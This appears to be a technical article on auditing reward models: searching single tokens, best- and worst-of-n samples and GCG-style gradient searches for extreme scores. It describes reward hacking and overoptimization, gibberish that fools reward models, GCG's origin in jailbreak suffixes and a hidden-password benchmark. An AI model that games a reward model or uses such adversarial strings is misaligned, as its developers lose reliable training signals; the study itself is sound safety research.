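For the "greatest" question, the MWLR ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens as the answer that most distinguishes Llama from Gemma. "Love" ranked second to last, just above a pair of asterisks, which open bold text. With larger Gemma models, "Love" ranked last.

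| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) compared with | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 1.29 | −0.64 |

Some other entries near the top of Llama's side, such as "Un", "Cur", "Har" and "Lib", are harder to interpret as values. They are probably the beginnings of longer words such as "curiosity" and "harmony", because a language model assigns probability to the next token, not to a complete answer. Gemma's larger vocabulary may hold some of these words whole, in which case their fragments score high only because the two models split the words differently. If "Har" does stand for "harmony", it is also a communion word on the side that is supposed to reflect agency.

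The result for "Freedom" and "Love" is more consistent. Christian and colleagues compared each of three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always among the two lowest tokens. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. The 21 comparisons are not independent, since they involve only ten models and one question. Larger models may concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which would widen the gap even if their values were no further apart.

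### Training matched reward models

Published reward models differ in more than their base model. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues removed such differences by training their own reward models from the small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss and gave the Gemma and Llama models in each pair identical data and settings. They trained some pairs on the Skywork collection, which has about 77,000 comparisons, and others on sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, which shares none with Skywork. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and searched the whole vocabulary again.

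In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models narrowed over the first four snapshots, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. Both models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. The preference data therefore made the two rankings more alike, but each model's final ranking still depended on its starting point.

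The source of the data made little difference to the final gap, but the amount did. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference between Gemma and Llama on these two dimensions. The Skywork collection, from which several leading reward models learned, falls short of that. Two further results make 100,000 look optimistic as a general figure:

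- A third base model, Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters, produced a reward model with an even stronger preference for communion than Gemma's. Its gap with the other two did not narrow during the Skywork run and was still there after 106,000 comparisons.
- The pair of published models in the previous section, with "LOVE" and "freedom" at the top, had learned from more than 630,000 comparisons and still showed a striking gap. Their developer used an extra training term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences. Nobody has isolated the effect of that term.

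The training method may matter too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Updating all the weights might erase more of the base model's influence. Runs on more data also had more training steps, so the effects of data and steps are hard to separate. However, the plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that more steps on the same comparisons would not have closed the gap.

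These runs also help explain why the obscure word "sonder" ranks near the top of the published Gemma-based model's list. It was the highest-scoring token in the new Gemma-based model after 1,000 steps on Skywork, and it was still in the top five at the end. It was not in the Llama-based model's top five at either point, though both models were trained on the same comparisons, so the preference most likely comes from Gemma rather than the raters. The Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token at the end was the last part of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licenses.

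An extreme output can reflect preferences inherited from the base model as well as those learned from the preference data. To separate the two, an auditor can check whether the base model already favors the same answer, or train a second reward model on the same data from a different base model. If the preference disappears in the second reward model, the data alone cannot have produced it. If it remains, the raters are a plausible source, but so are the base models, because both were probably trained on much of the same text.

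A preference for communion could come entirely from Gemma and still affect which of two paragraphs the reward model scores higher, so a preference isn't an artifact just because it was inherited.

### Evidence from longer responses

One-word answers may exaggerate the base model's influence. Training mostly compares much longer responses, so it constrains the scores of single words only indirectly, and the base model can affect them more.

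An older experiment shows that pretraining also affects choices among full-length responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these cases must involve responses of almost equal quality, where a tiny change in score changes the winner. But a reward model's picks got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from models that didn't, which near-ties alone would not explain.

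Unlike those chance differences, the ones between Gemma and Llama are systematic. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) looked for a systematic effect in ordinary answers. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (an open model derived from Llama) rank them. Each group ranked the answers of its own base model or family slightly higher than the other groups did. The preference remained among reward models trained on the same data.

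A related measurement in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large such effects are. The study scored 4,800 responses with five reward models and calculated how typical each response was of a given language model, relative to a panel of others. The average absolute correlation between typicality and reward was only about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16% of the variance. Some of this correlation could come from the preference data, which often contain responses written by the same model families.

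Both studies concern the style of whole models, not agency or communion. A simple missing experiment would be to write pairs of full-length answers that differ mainly in whether they stress independence or relationships, and check whether Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models disagree about them.

Studies of language models after preference training offer closer evidence on values. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, one for each combination of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. They had the models choose what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. The base model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the method, and the largest changes came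 in the first quarter of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that a language model's values are mostly in place after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it imitates example answers, and that preference training rarely changes them much.

Developers also have a practical reason to take the reward model and the language model from the same family. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model against reward models with a different starting point, it performed significantly worse on standard tasks than when trained against matched ones. But a matched reference policy and reward model may share a preference, and the closed-form solution multiplies the two effects. If the reference policy gives a communion answer twice as often as an agency answer, and the reward model scores the communion answer 0.5 points higher, the optimal model at β = 0.5 gives the communion answer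 more than five times as often as the other. The KL penalty does not reduce the part of the preference that the reference policy already has.

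## Taking the best and worst of many ordinary samples

A search over single tokens scores every token, but few of them would pass for a real answer. Sampling full-length responses from a language model produces texts that the model actually wrote in reply to the prompt, though these are a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

### The procedure

A researcher samples n responses from the reference policy for each of a hundred or more prompts, then scores the responses and ranks them within each prompt. For each prompt, the researcher reads the top five, the bottom five and five picked at random. The random responses are needed to tell whether a habit is specific to the highest-scoring responses or common to everything the language model writes.

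Developers also use best-of-n to improve answers, usually with a small n. *RewardBench 2* reports a test in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a Tulu model. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy tests are therefore already a good guide to how well a reward model selects at small n, and reading the highest- and lowest-scoring texts can add more at larger n.

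One large pool of responses also gives the results for every smaller n. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, a 2024 paper, describes the standard estimator. If N responses are sorted from lowest to highest score, the chance that the response in position i is the best of n drawn without replacement is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of four and n = 2, the chances are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Reversing the order gives the chances for worst-of-n. An auditor can use these chances as weights to average any property of the selected response, such as its length or number of bullet points, and plot the average against n.

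### How far selection can reach

The highest- and lowest-scoring responses are both fluent because they are picked from ordinary samples. A response can be picked only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. Taking the best of 1,000 samples therefore makes no response more than 1,000 times as likely as it was. A strange string with a probability of one in a trillion will practically never appear, however high its score.

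Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to ask how common a kind of response is. If one response in 10,000 switches language halfway through, a pool of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, so finding none is very weak evidence that behavior this rare is absent. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind of response with frequency p, an auditor needs about 3/p samples, or 30,000 in this case.

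The usual measure of how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy is

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers treat this formula for the divergence as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. If a model gives just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the same response rarely appears twice, which is normal for long answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

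If scores on a prompt follow a bell curve, the expected highest score among n samples rises above the mean very slowly, growing roughly like √(2 log n) standard deviations. The expected lowest score is the same distance below the mean.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Ceiling for any policy at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
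| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

The last column, √(2 · KL), is a ceiling on the score gain. It follows from an inequality that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses to bound how much quality any policy can gain. The inequality holds for any score with a bell-curve distribution under the reference policy. Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling, so a method that finds much higher scores must have moved further from ordinary text.

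### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest-scoring of 100 responses scores on average 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 above the mean. Quality and error each account for half of that, because they vary equally, so the response's true quality is about 1.77 above average. Choosing by true quality instead would give a response 2.51 above average.

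Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version. For bell curves,

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, its variance is a quarter as large, and 80% of the winner's lead comes from higher quality. The same reasoning applies to the worst of n. With equal variances, the lowest-scoring of 100 responses is rated 3.55 below the mean but is only 1.77 worse than average, because error lowered its score by the other 1.77.

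This effect hurts someone who wants a good answer but helps an auditor. "Error" here means everything in the score other than quality, including a steady bonus for length or confident phrasing. Random responses have an average error of zero, while the top and bottom responses have large errors in opposite directions. If the error comes from one trait, that trait will recur in the top responses across many prompts, but if it comes from thousands of small quirks, those responses will have nothing visible in common and reading them will reveal little.

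### Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves

In this simple model, quality keeps rising with n, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues found that in practice quality can fall. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the response it scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that pick.

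With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.25, or n ≈ 430, with a gain of 1.01. By n = 60,000 the gain has fallen to 0.85, though the proxy's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

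Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection could be stronger before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Selecting among samples from a language model with six billion parameters raised the gold reward less than selecting among samples from one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also printed the winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters:

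| n | Winning response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer to the riddle scores highest at n = 10, but at larger n it is outscored by longer sentences that define something in technical language. An auditor should look for that shared form, though one riddle is not enough to establish it. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is only a stand-in for human judgment, and the curves cannot capture its own errors.

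### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to winning samples that lie outside the proxy's training distribution, where its scores are unreliable. If so, the top samples at large n are partly artifacts of the proxy's errors, even though they read well. But the proxies were trained on the language model's own responses, so these samples are of kinds that were rare in the training data rather than entirely absent from it.

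Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation that needs no unfamiliar text. Take questions with right and wrong answers, and suppose that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. At small n the average decides and selection helps. At large n the spread decides, and the winner is increasingly likely to be wrong. With means μ and standard deviations σ for right (c) and wrong (w) answers, the changeover comes at roughly

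n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If right answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether best-of-100 is safe. On this account, the extremes reflect how the reward model scores ordinary wrong answers, some of which get very high scores. The two explanations are compatible, and later experiments support parts of both.

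Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a public reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels corrupted. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall appeared even with clean labels and was more pronounced with corrupted labels and with less training data. In some runs the gold reward fell from the start. In others it dropped or stayed flat at moderate n and then rose, a pattern they call "reward grokking".

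More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The peak gain in gold reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%.

### Remedies, and their use in an inspection

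The simplest remedy is to choose the right n. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds it using responses that have both proxy and gold scores. In their toy example, quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy's ranking and falls to zero at the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winner's average quality is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100. An auditor should therefore also read responses around the 90th percentile, because if those are better than the winners, the top of the ranking is unreliable.

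HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. This is not true of every reward model. For example, suppose good responses lie only between the 65th and 75th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and between the 99.8th and 99.95th. The highest-scoring sample is then good 15% of the time at n = 3, 4% at n = 30 and 47% at n = 1,000. Plotting the whole curve is safer than relying on a solver that looks for one peak.

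Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy they had deliberately made wrong at the top. Even when only the top 5% was wrong, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. Soft best-of-n is also useful for inspection. Setting λ = 1/β gives the same weights as the closed-form solution for the trained model, so picks from a large pool approximate what ideal training at that β would produce. Real reinforcement learning can behave differently, especially if a few errors are enormous.

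In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network on a language model's typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, so the method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They drew up to 512 responses per problem from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the accuracy of the selected answers on three reasoning tests. The network was trained only on responses to problems from the first test, which covers school mathematics.

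| Accuracy, best n → n = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. This supports the view that the highest-scoring responses in a large pool are often unusual in ways that mislead the reward model, even when every response is fluent. But part of the gain comes from filtering out badly formatted responses, not from judging the mathematics better. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that many high-scoring responses ignored it. The main results also come from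 one fairly small reward model.

The prediction error is most useful to an auditor when read alongside each score. High scores on unusual responses are the most likely to be artifacts. A high score on a typical but wrong answer is more worrying, because a language model already writes such answers often.

### What the bottom of the list adds

Worst-of-n can reveal good responses that the reward model scores badly, which best-of-n never shows because it selects only the highest-scoring response. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a short, correct solution to a problem about counting rodents in a pet shop, written in the required format, ranked 976th of 1,000. On another problem, about laundry, a long, incorrect calculation ranked near the top.

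Such mistakes matter because training makes low-scoring responses rarer. At β = 1, a response that scores 5 points below another that was equally likely before training ends up about 150 times rarer than it in the optimal model. If correct but brief answers, or polite disagreements with the user, repeatedly score lowest, training will tend to remove them, and nobody reading the trained model's output would notice that they were missing.

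The highest- and lowest-scoring samples can also differ in reliability. In Yano and colleagues' setting, wrong answers displace right ones at the top when n is large if their scores have a lower average and a wider spread. They also fill the bottom at every n, so the lowest-scoring samples still reliably show what the reward model penalizes. If right answers have the wider spread, wrong answers stay out of the top, but right answers eventually fill the bottom as n grows.

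The lowest-scoring samples may also be more distinctive than the highest-scoring ones. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold model's scores for four prompts, and all four had a negative skew, from −0.75 to −0.22, meaning a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. With that skew, the lowest of several thousand samples is further from the average than the highest. The single-token searches had the opposite skew, probably because most tokens are bad answers and only a few are good, while a competent language model mostly writes acceptable answers with a few failures.

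Little published work examines the lowest-scoring samples in this way. Papers that report worst-of-k results usually use them to measure how consistent a language model is. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) takes the lowest-scoring of k answers to see how badly a trained model can fail, and *CARM* (2026) checks whether all k answers are correct. The gold-model studies select only high-scoring responses. Khalaf and colleagues already have proxy and gold scores for about ten million responses, so they could check whether the responses with the lowest proxy scores are also bad by the gold scores without generating new samples.

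### Setting up the search

Beirami and colleagues show that the reward model ranks the highest-scoring of n responses above a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, a limit that is already 94% at n = 16. Going from 100 to 1,000 responses takes ten times as much compute and raises the expected best score by only 0.73 standard deviations. A reasonable default is to sample 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts and read the highest-scoring ones at n = 16, 100 and 1,000. Beyond that, more prompts are usually a better use of compute than more responses per prompt, unless the aim is to find a rare behavior.

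The first choice of language model to sample from is the one that reward training will start from, since training will reweight its responses. But a flaw in the reward model stays hidden if this model never produces the kind of text that triggers it. A second pool of samples from a different model family is an easy way to check for such flaws. It also shows whether a pattern among the highest-scoring texts comes from the reward model or only from one language model's style.

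**Temperature** controls how often the language model picks less likely tokens. At temperature 1 the model samples from its actual distribution, and the KL figures above measure distance from that distribution. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 10,000 times as likely at 0.5 and only 10 times as likely at 2. Rare responses therefore seldom appear at low temperatures, while high temperatures produce a lot of broken text. Aouad and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not exclude unlikely tokens, which is a sensible default. They also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. An auditor who uses a cap like this should mark the responses that hit it, because the lowest-scoring responses may mostly be answers cut off in mid-sentence.

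Longer answers often score higher, sometimes because they are better. One way to separate length from other traits is to fit a line that predicts score from length within each prompt, then sort the responses again by how far they score above or below it. The original list is still worth keeping because the correction also removes any real quality that comes with length. If the winners change completely after the correction, length mostly determined the original winners.

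**Shared superficial traits.** A trait that correlates with the score is much more visible at the extremes than in ordinary samples. If the relationship is linear with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 responses has on average 1.25 standard deviations more of the trait than a typical response. With a correlation of 0.1, the excess is only 0.25, which is too little to notice on one prompt, but the average excess across 100 prompts is about 2.5 times its standard error. Counting obvious candidates, such as headings, opening praise, hedges, exclamation marks and definitions, in the top, random and bottom groups on every prompt is therefore better than relying on impressions. A language model can suggest further candidates. A trait is suspicious if it becomes steadily more common among the top-scoring responses as the number of samples per prompt grows and appears where it serves no purpose,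 like a heading above a one-line answer.

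## Building extreme responses with gradients

Gradient search uses the reward model's weights to estimate which changes to a response would raise or lower its score, then tries the most promising ones. It can find strings that no language model would produce, whereas sampling can only return text that a language model already writes fairly often. The auditor needs access to the weights, and the results are often hard to read.

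### Why gradient ascent does not work directly on text

For images, the method of Erhan and colleagues comes down to one repeated update, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x,

where x is the image, f is the activation and η is the step size. Every step gives another valid image.

The model's first layer replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding, which it looks up in a table. A program can compute the gradient for that vector and move it slightly, but the moved vector won't match any row of the table, so no text corresponds to it.

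Thompson and colleagues review two ways around this. One is to optimize the vectors freely and then replace each with the embedding of the nearest token, but this replacement can lose most of the activation. The other is to keep a weighted mixture of all tokens at each position and shift the weights until one token dominates. Earlier researchers had moderate success with mixtures on small models but failed with BERT, a 2018 language model.

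Mixtures have since worked on at least one reward model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. They appended 100 tokens to flawed solutions and optimized them as mixtures, with a penalty that pushed each mixture towards a single token. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight others. The resulting strings were made of real tokens but were not fluent text. They consisted mostly of connectors such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. The method had little effect on two models with seven billion parameters.

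### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

Zou and colleagues devised Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 to find suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests. GCG works with actual tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to try.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, explain how a gradient can exist for a choice between tokens. Each token is written as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not. If E_a is the embedding of the current token at position i, E_v that of a possible replacement, and g_i the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position, the estimated effect of the swap is

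change in score ≈ (E_v − E_a) · g_i.

A search for a high-scoring response then repeats five steps:

1. Score the current response and compute the gradient, which gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Build a batch of candidates, each of which replaces one token of the response with a random choice from the shortlist for that position.
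4. Score every candidate exactly with the reward model.
5. Keep the best candidate and return to step 1.

To search for a low-scoring response, the program shortlists the lowest estimates and keeps the lowest-scoring candidate.

A 20-token response in Gemma's vocabulary has about 5.1 million possible single-token swaps. At a thousand responses a second, scoring all of them would take 85 minutes for each step of the search. With k = 512, the shortlists hold 10,240 swaps in total, and scoring a random batch of 256 of them takes about a quarter of a second.

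The exact scoring in step 4 is essential because the gradient estimates are poor. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimates on internal features of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Among the swaps that GCG proposed, those with the best estimates were only slightly more likely than the others to be improvements, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient also undervalued many useful swaps, mostly to punctuation and formatting tokens. That could matter for reward models, because formatting marks can add several points to a score. Adding some swaps to each batch that a language model suggests without the gradient helps guard against this and takes little extra compute.

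### Adapting the search to a reward score

In its original use, GCG minimizes the difference between a chat model's reply and a target reply. Christian and colleagues replaced this with the squared difference between the reward score and a target value. The target must lie beyond any score the search could reach. With a target of 100, a response that scores 9 correctly has a smaller loss than one that scores 8, but with a target of 8, the search would select the lower-scoring response. Using the negative of the score as the loss avoids this problem.

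The search can also get stuck in a loop on short strings. With only two or three positions to change, it may swap a token and then swap it back because that is the best swap available. Christian and colleagues adopted changes from a later version, Faster-GCG, and found them especially important for strings of two to five tokens. To break a loop, it is enough to record the strings already scored and not return to them.

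GCG never adds or removes tokens, so the result is always as long as the starting text.

### What the search found on one reward model

Christian and colleagues ran the search on the small Gemma reward model and published about twenty of the strings it found. Formatting accounts for much of the gap between the best short answers to the "greatest" question and the best single token. "LOVE" scores 4.56 alone and 9.05 when bolded with double asterisks, close to the highest short string's score of 9.45.

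Christian and colleagues also listed the most likely first tokens when the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model of the same size answers the question. The pair of asterisks comes second, after "Love". A chat model might well write a one-word answer in bold, so a model in training could gain the extra points without writing gibberish.

The six lowest short strings, which scored between −11.2 and −12.6, are much less like anything a chat model would write. Five contain fragments of code. Three contain "Jews" or "jewish", including both strings for the "worst" question. This makes it less likely that the word appeared by chance, though it always appeared next to code.

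For longer strings, Christian and colleagues dropped "in one word" from the question and started from texts of up to about 20 tokens.

| Question | Direction | Starting text | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | Up | A row of x's | "authentic Love" in bold, with greetings to a friend | 9.68 |
| Best thing ever | Up | A statement that the answer is subjective | A garbled version of it, with congratulations | 9.34 |
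| Best thing ever | Down | High-scoring single tokens such as "LOVE" and "bliss" | Code fragments | −16.25 |
| Best thing ever | Down | A row of x's | Code fragments | −16.97 |
| Worst thing ever | Up | A row of x's | A claim that the answer is "Never measurable", with praise for the response | 7.52 |
| Worst thing ever | Down | A row of x's | Code fragments | −15.75 |

Most of the high-scoring strings are ungrammatical and enthusiastic, and many contain emoji. The string that scored 9.68 includes "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!". The code fragments among the lowest-scoring strings seem to depend little on the starting text, because the search reached them even when it started from a list of the words the model scores highest.

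Christian and colleagues also note that answers calling the question subjective score well for both "best" and "worst", as "depends" did among the single tokens. The evidence is stronger for "worst", where even the search that started with x's ended in a hedge. For "best", that search ended in praise of love, and the hedged answer came from a search that started with a hedge.

With longer strings, the lowest score fell from −12.6 to −17.0, while the highest rose only from 9.45 to 9.68, on a slightly different question. The reward model may have a ceiling near 10 for this kind of question, or the search may have stalled. Results from another reward model suggest that a stall is quite possible. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce gibberish that averaged 43.8 on a reward model where GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5 and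 random tokens −3.4. The two reward models' scales are not comparable, but similar reference scores for the Gemma model would help show whether 9.68 is high for it.

Christian and colleagues describe the multi-token search as a proof of concept. The strings come from one reward model and closely related questions, so we can use them to form hypotheses about that model, but not to draw conclusions about reward models in general.

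### How much the starting text matters

GCG accepts one swap at a time, so it can reach a local optimum, a string that no single swap on its shortlists improves, even if changing two tokens together would. This is especially likely when an important word consists of two tokens, since adding either half alone may not help.

*ContextBench* includes a clear example of this weakness. The benchmark contains language models whose behavior changes when they are given a hidden password, and the task is to recover the password. GCG found a one-token password in 2.5% of its outputs, and a more elaborate search found it in 5.1%. Neither found a password of two or three tokens, because part of a password had no effect without the rest. Token-by-token search could miss a stock phrase in the same way if a reward model gives a bonus only for the complete phrase.

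Even when a search succeeds, the result varies widely between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran an extended version of GCG 60 times on one neuron of a language model, starting each time from different random tokens. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so an auditor who ran the search once could have underestimated the maximum by a factor of four.

Cardoso and colleagues separated the effect of the starting text from that of chance during the search. Runs that began with identical text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest value found in a large body of text. In 62% of cases, a starting text written by a language model led to a better result than one made of random tokens. That figure probably overstates the general advantage, because the researchers had chosen the two texts that did best and worst in an earlier test.

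### Adding a fluency term

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the extended version that Thompson and colleagues published in 2024, adds a penalty for text that a language model finds unlikely. Applied to a reward model, its objective would be

r(x, y) − λ · H(y),

where λ is the fluency weight and H(y) is the cross-entropy, the average over the tokens of −log(probability of the token given the text before it). Its exponential is the perplexity. At λ = 0 with a single string, EPO is the same as GCG.

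A good value of λ is hard to know in advance, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight strings, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step they made 32 altered copies of each string, pooled all 256, and for each λ kept the copy that scored best on the objective with that λ. This gives a trade-off curve of the highest score found at each level of fluency.

One of their tests looked for text that didn't contain the word "dog" but would make a language model predict it next. The score was how far "dog" was ahead of the next most likely token.

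| Text found | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 72 | −1.58 |
| The same, ending "rile your" | 94 | 1.13 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 3.24 |
| "canine" and "reading", followed by fragments and symbols | 18,840 | 4.62 |

Raising the perplexity from 94 to 208 gains 2.1 points, while raising it another ninetyfold gains only 1.4. The text about things that can "rile your" dog is also more informative than the string of symbols.

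The shape of this curve helps determine whether a reward model's extreme is an artifact. If the score is already well above that of ordinary answers while the text is still fluent, the same preference can affect responses that people would read. If the score rises only after the text stops being fluent, the extreme probably depends on off-distribution text.

The fluency weight also has a natural interpretation for reward models, provided that the reference policy supplies the probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the closed-form solution for the trained model, multiplying by β and dropping the term that depends only on the prompt leaves

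r(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y | x) = r(x, y) − βn · H(y)

for a response of n tokens. With λ = βn, the search therefore looks for the single response that ideal training would make most likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and n = 20, so λ = 2. A garbled string with a cross-entropy of 6 nats per token pays a penalty of 12 points, and an ordinary answer at 1 nat pays 2, so the string wins only if its score is more than 10 points higher. The single most likely response may still be untypical of what the trained model writes, because a great many other responses share the remaining probability.

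### Does fluency help?

Published tests of the fluency term concern internal features of language models, and they measure success differently. *ContextBench* has 205 tasks requiring text that strongly activates a feature, and counts only results with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Within that range, EPO activated 92% of features more strongly than GCG did. But Cardoso and colleagues, who compared activations without a fluency requirement, found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of features. They ran GCG from six independent starts, but used a similar effort for EPO on variations of a few related strings.

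The two results are compatible because most of GCG's output in *ContextBench* was too garbled to count, and EPO trades some activation for readable text. Cardoso and colleagues confirmed this tradeoff by adding a fluency penalty to GCG. Activations fell further as they increased the penalty's weight.

They also asked three raters whether the text made it clear what a feature responds to. Across 60 features, a moderate fluency penalty made no significant difference, while text with higher activation was generally easier to interpret. Their own method, ADAPT, also avoids bad starting points, by first building several strings from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. It then improves each string separately, using both gradient-based swaps and swaps proposed by the language model. ADAPT beat GCG on 70% of features and received clearly better ratings.

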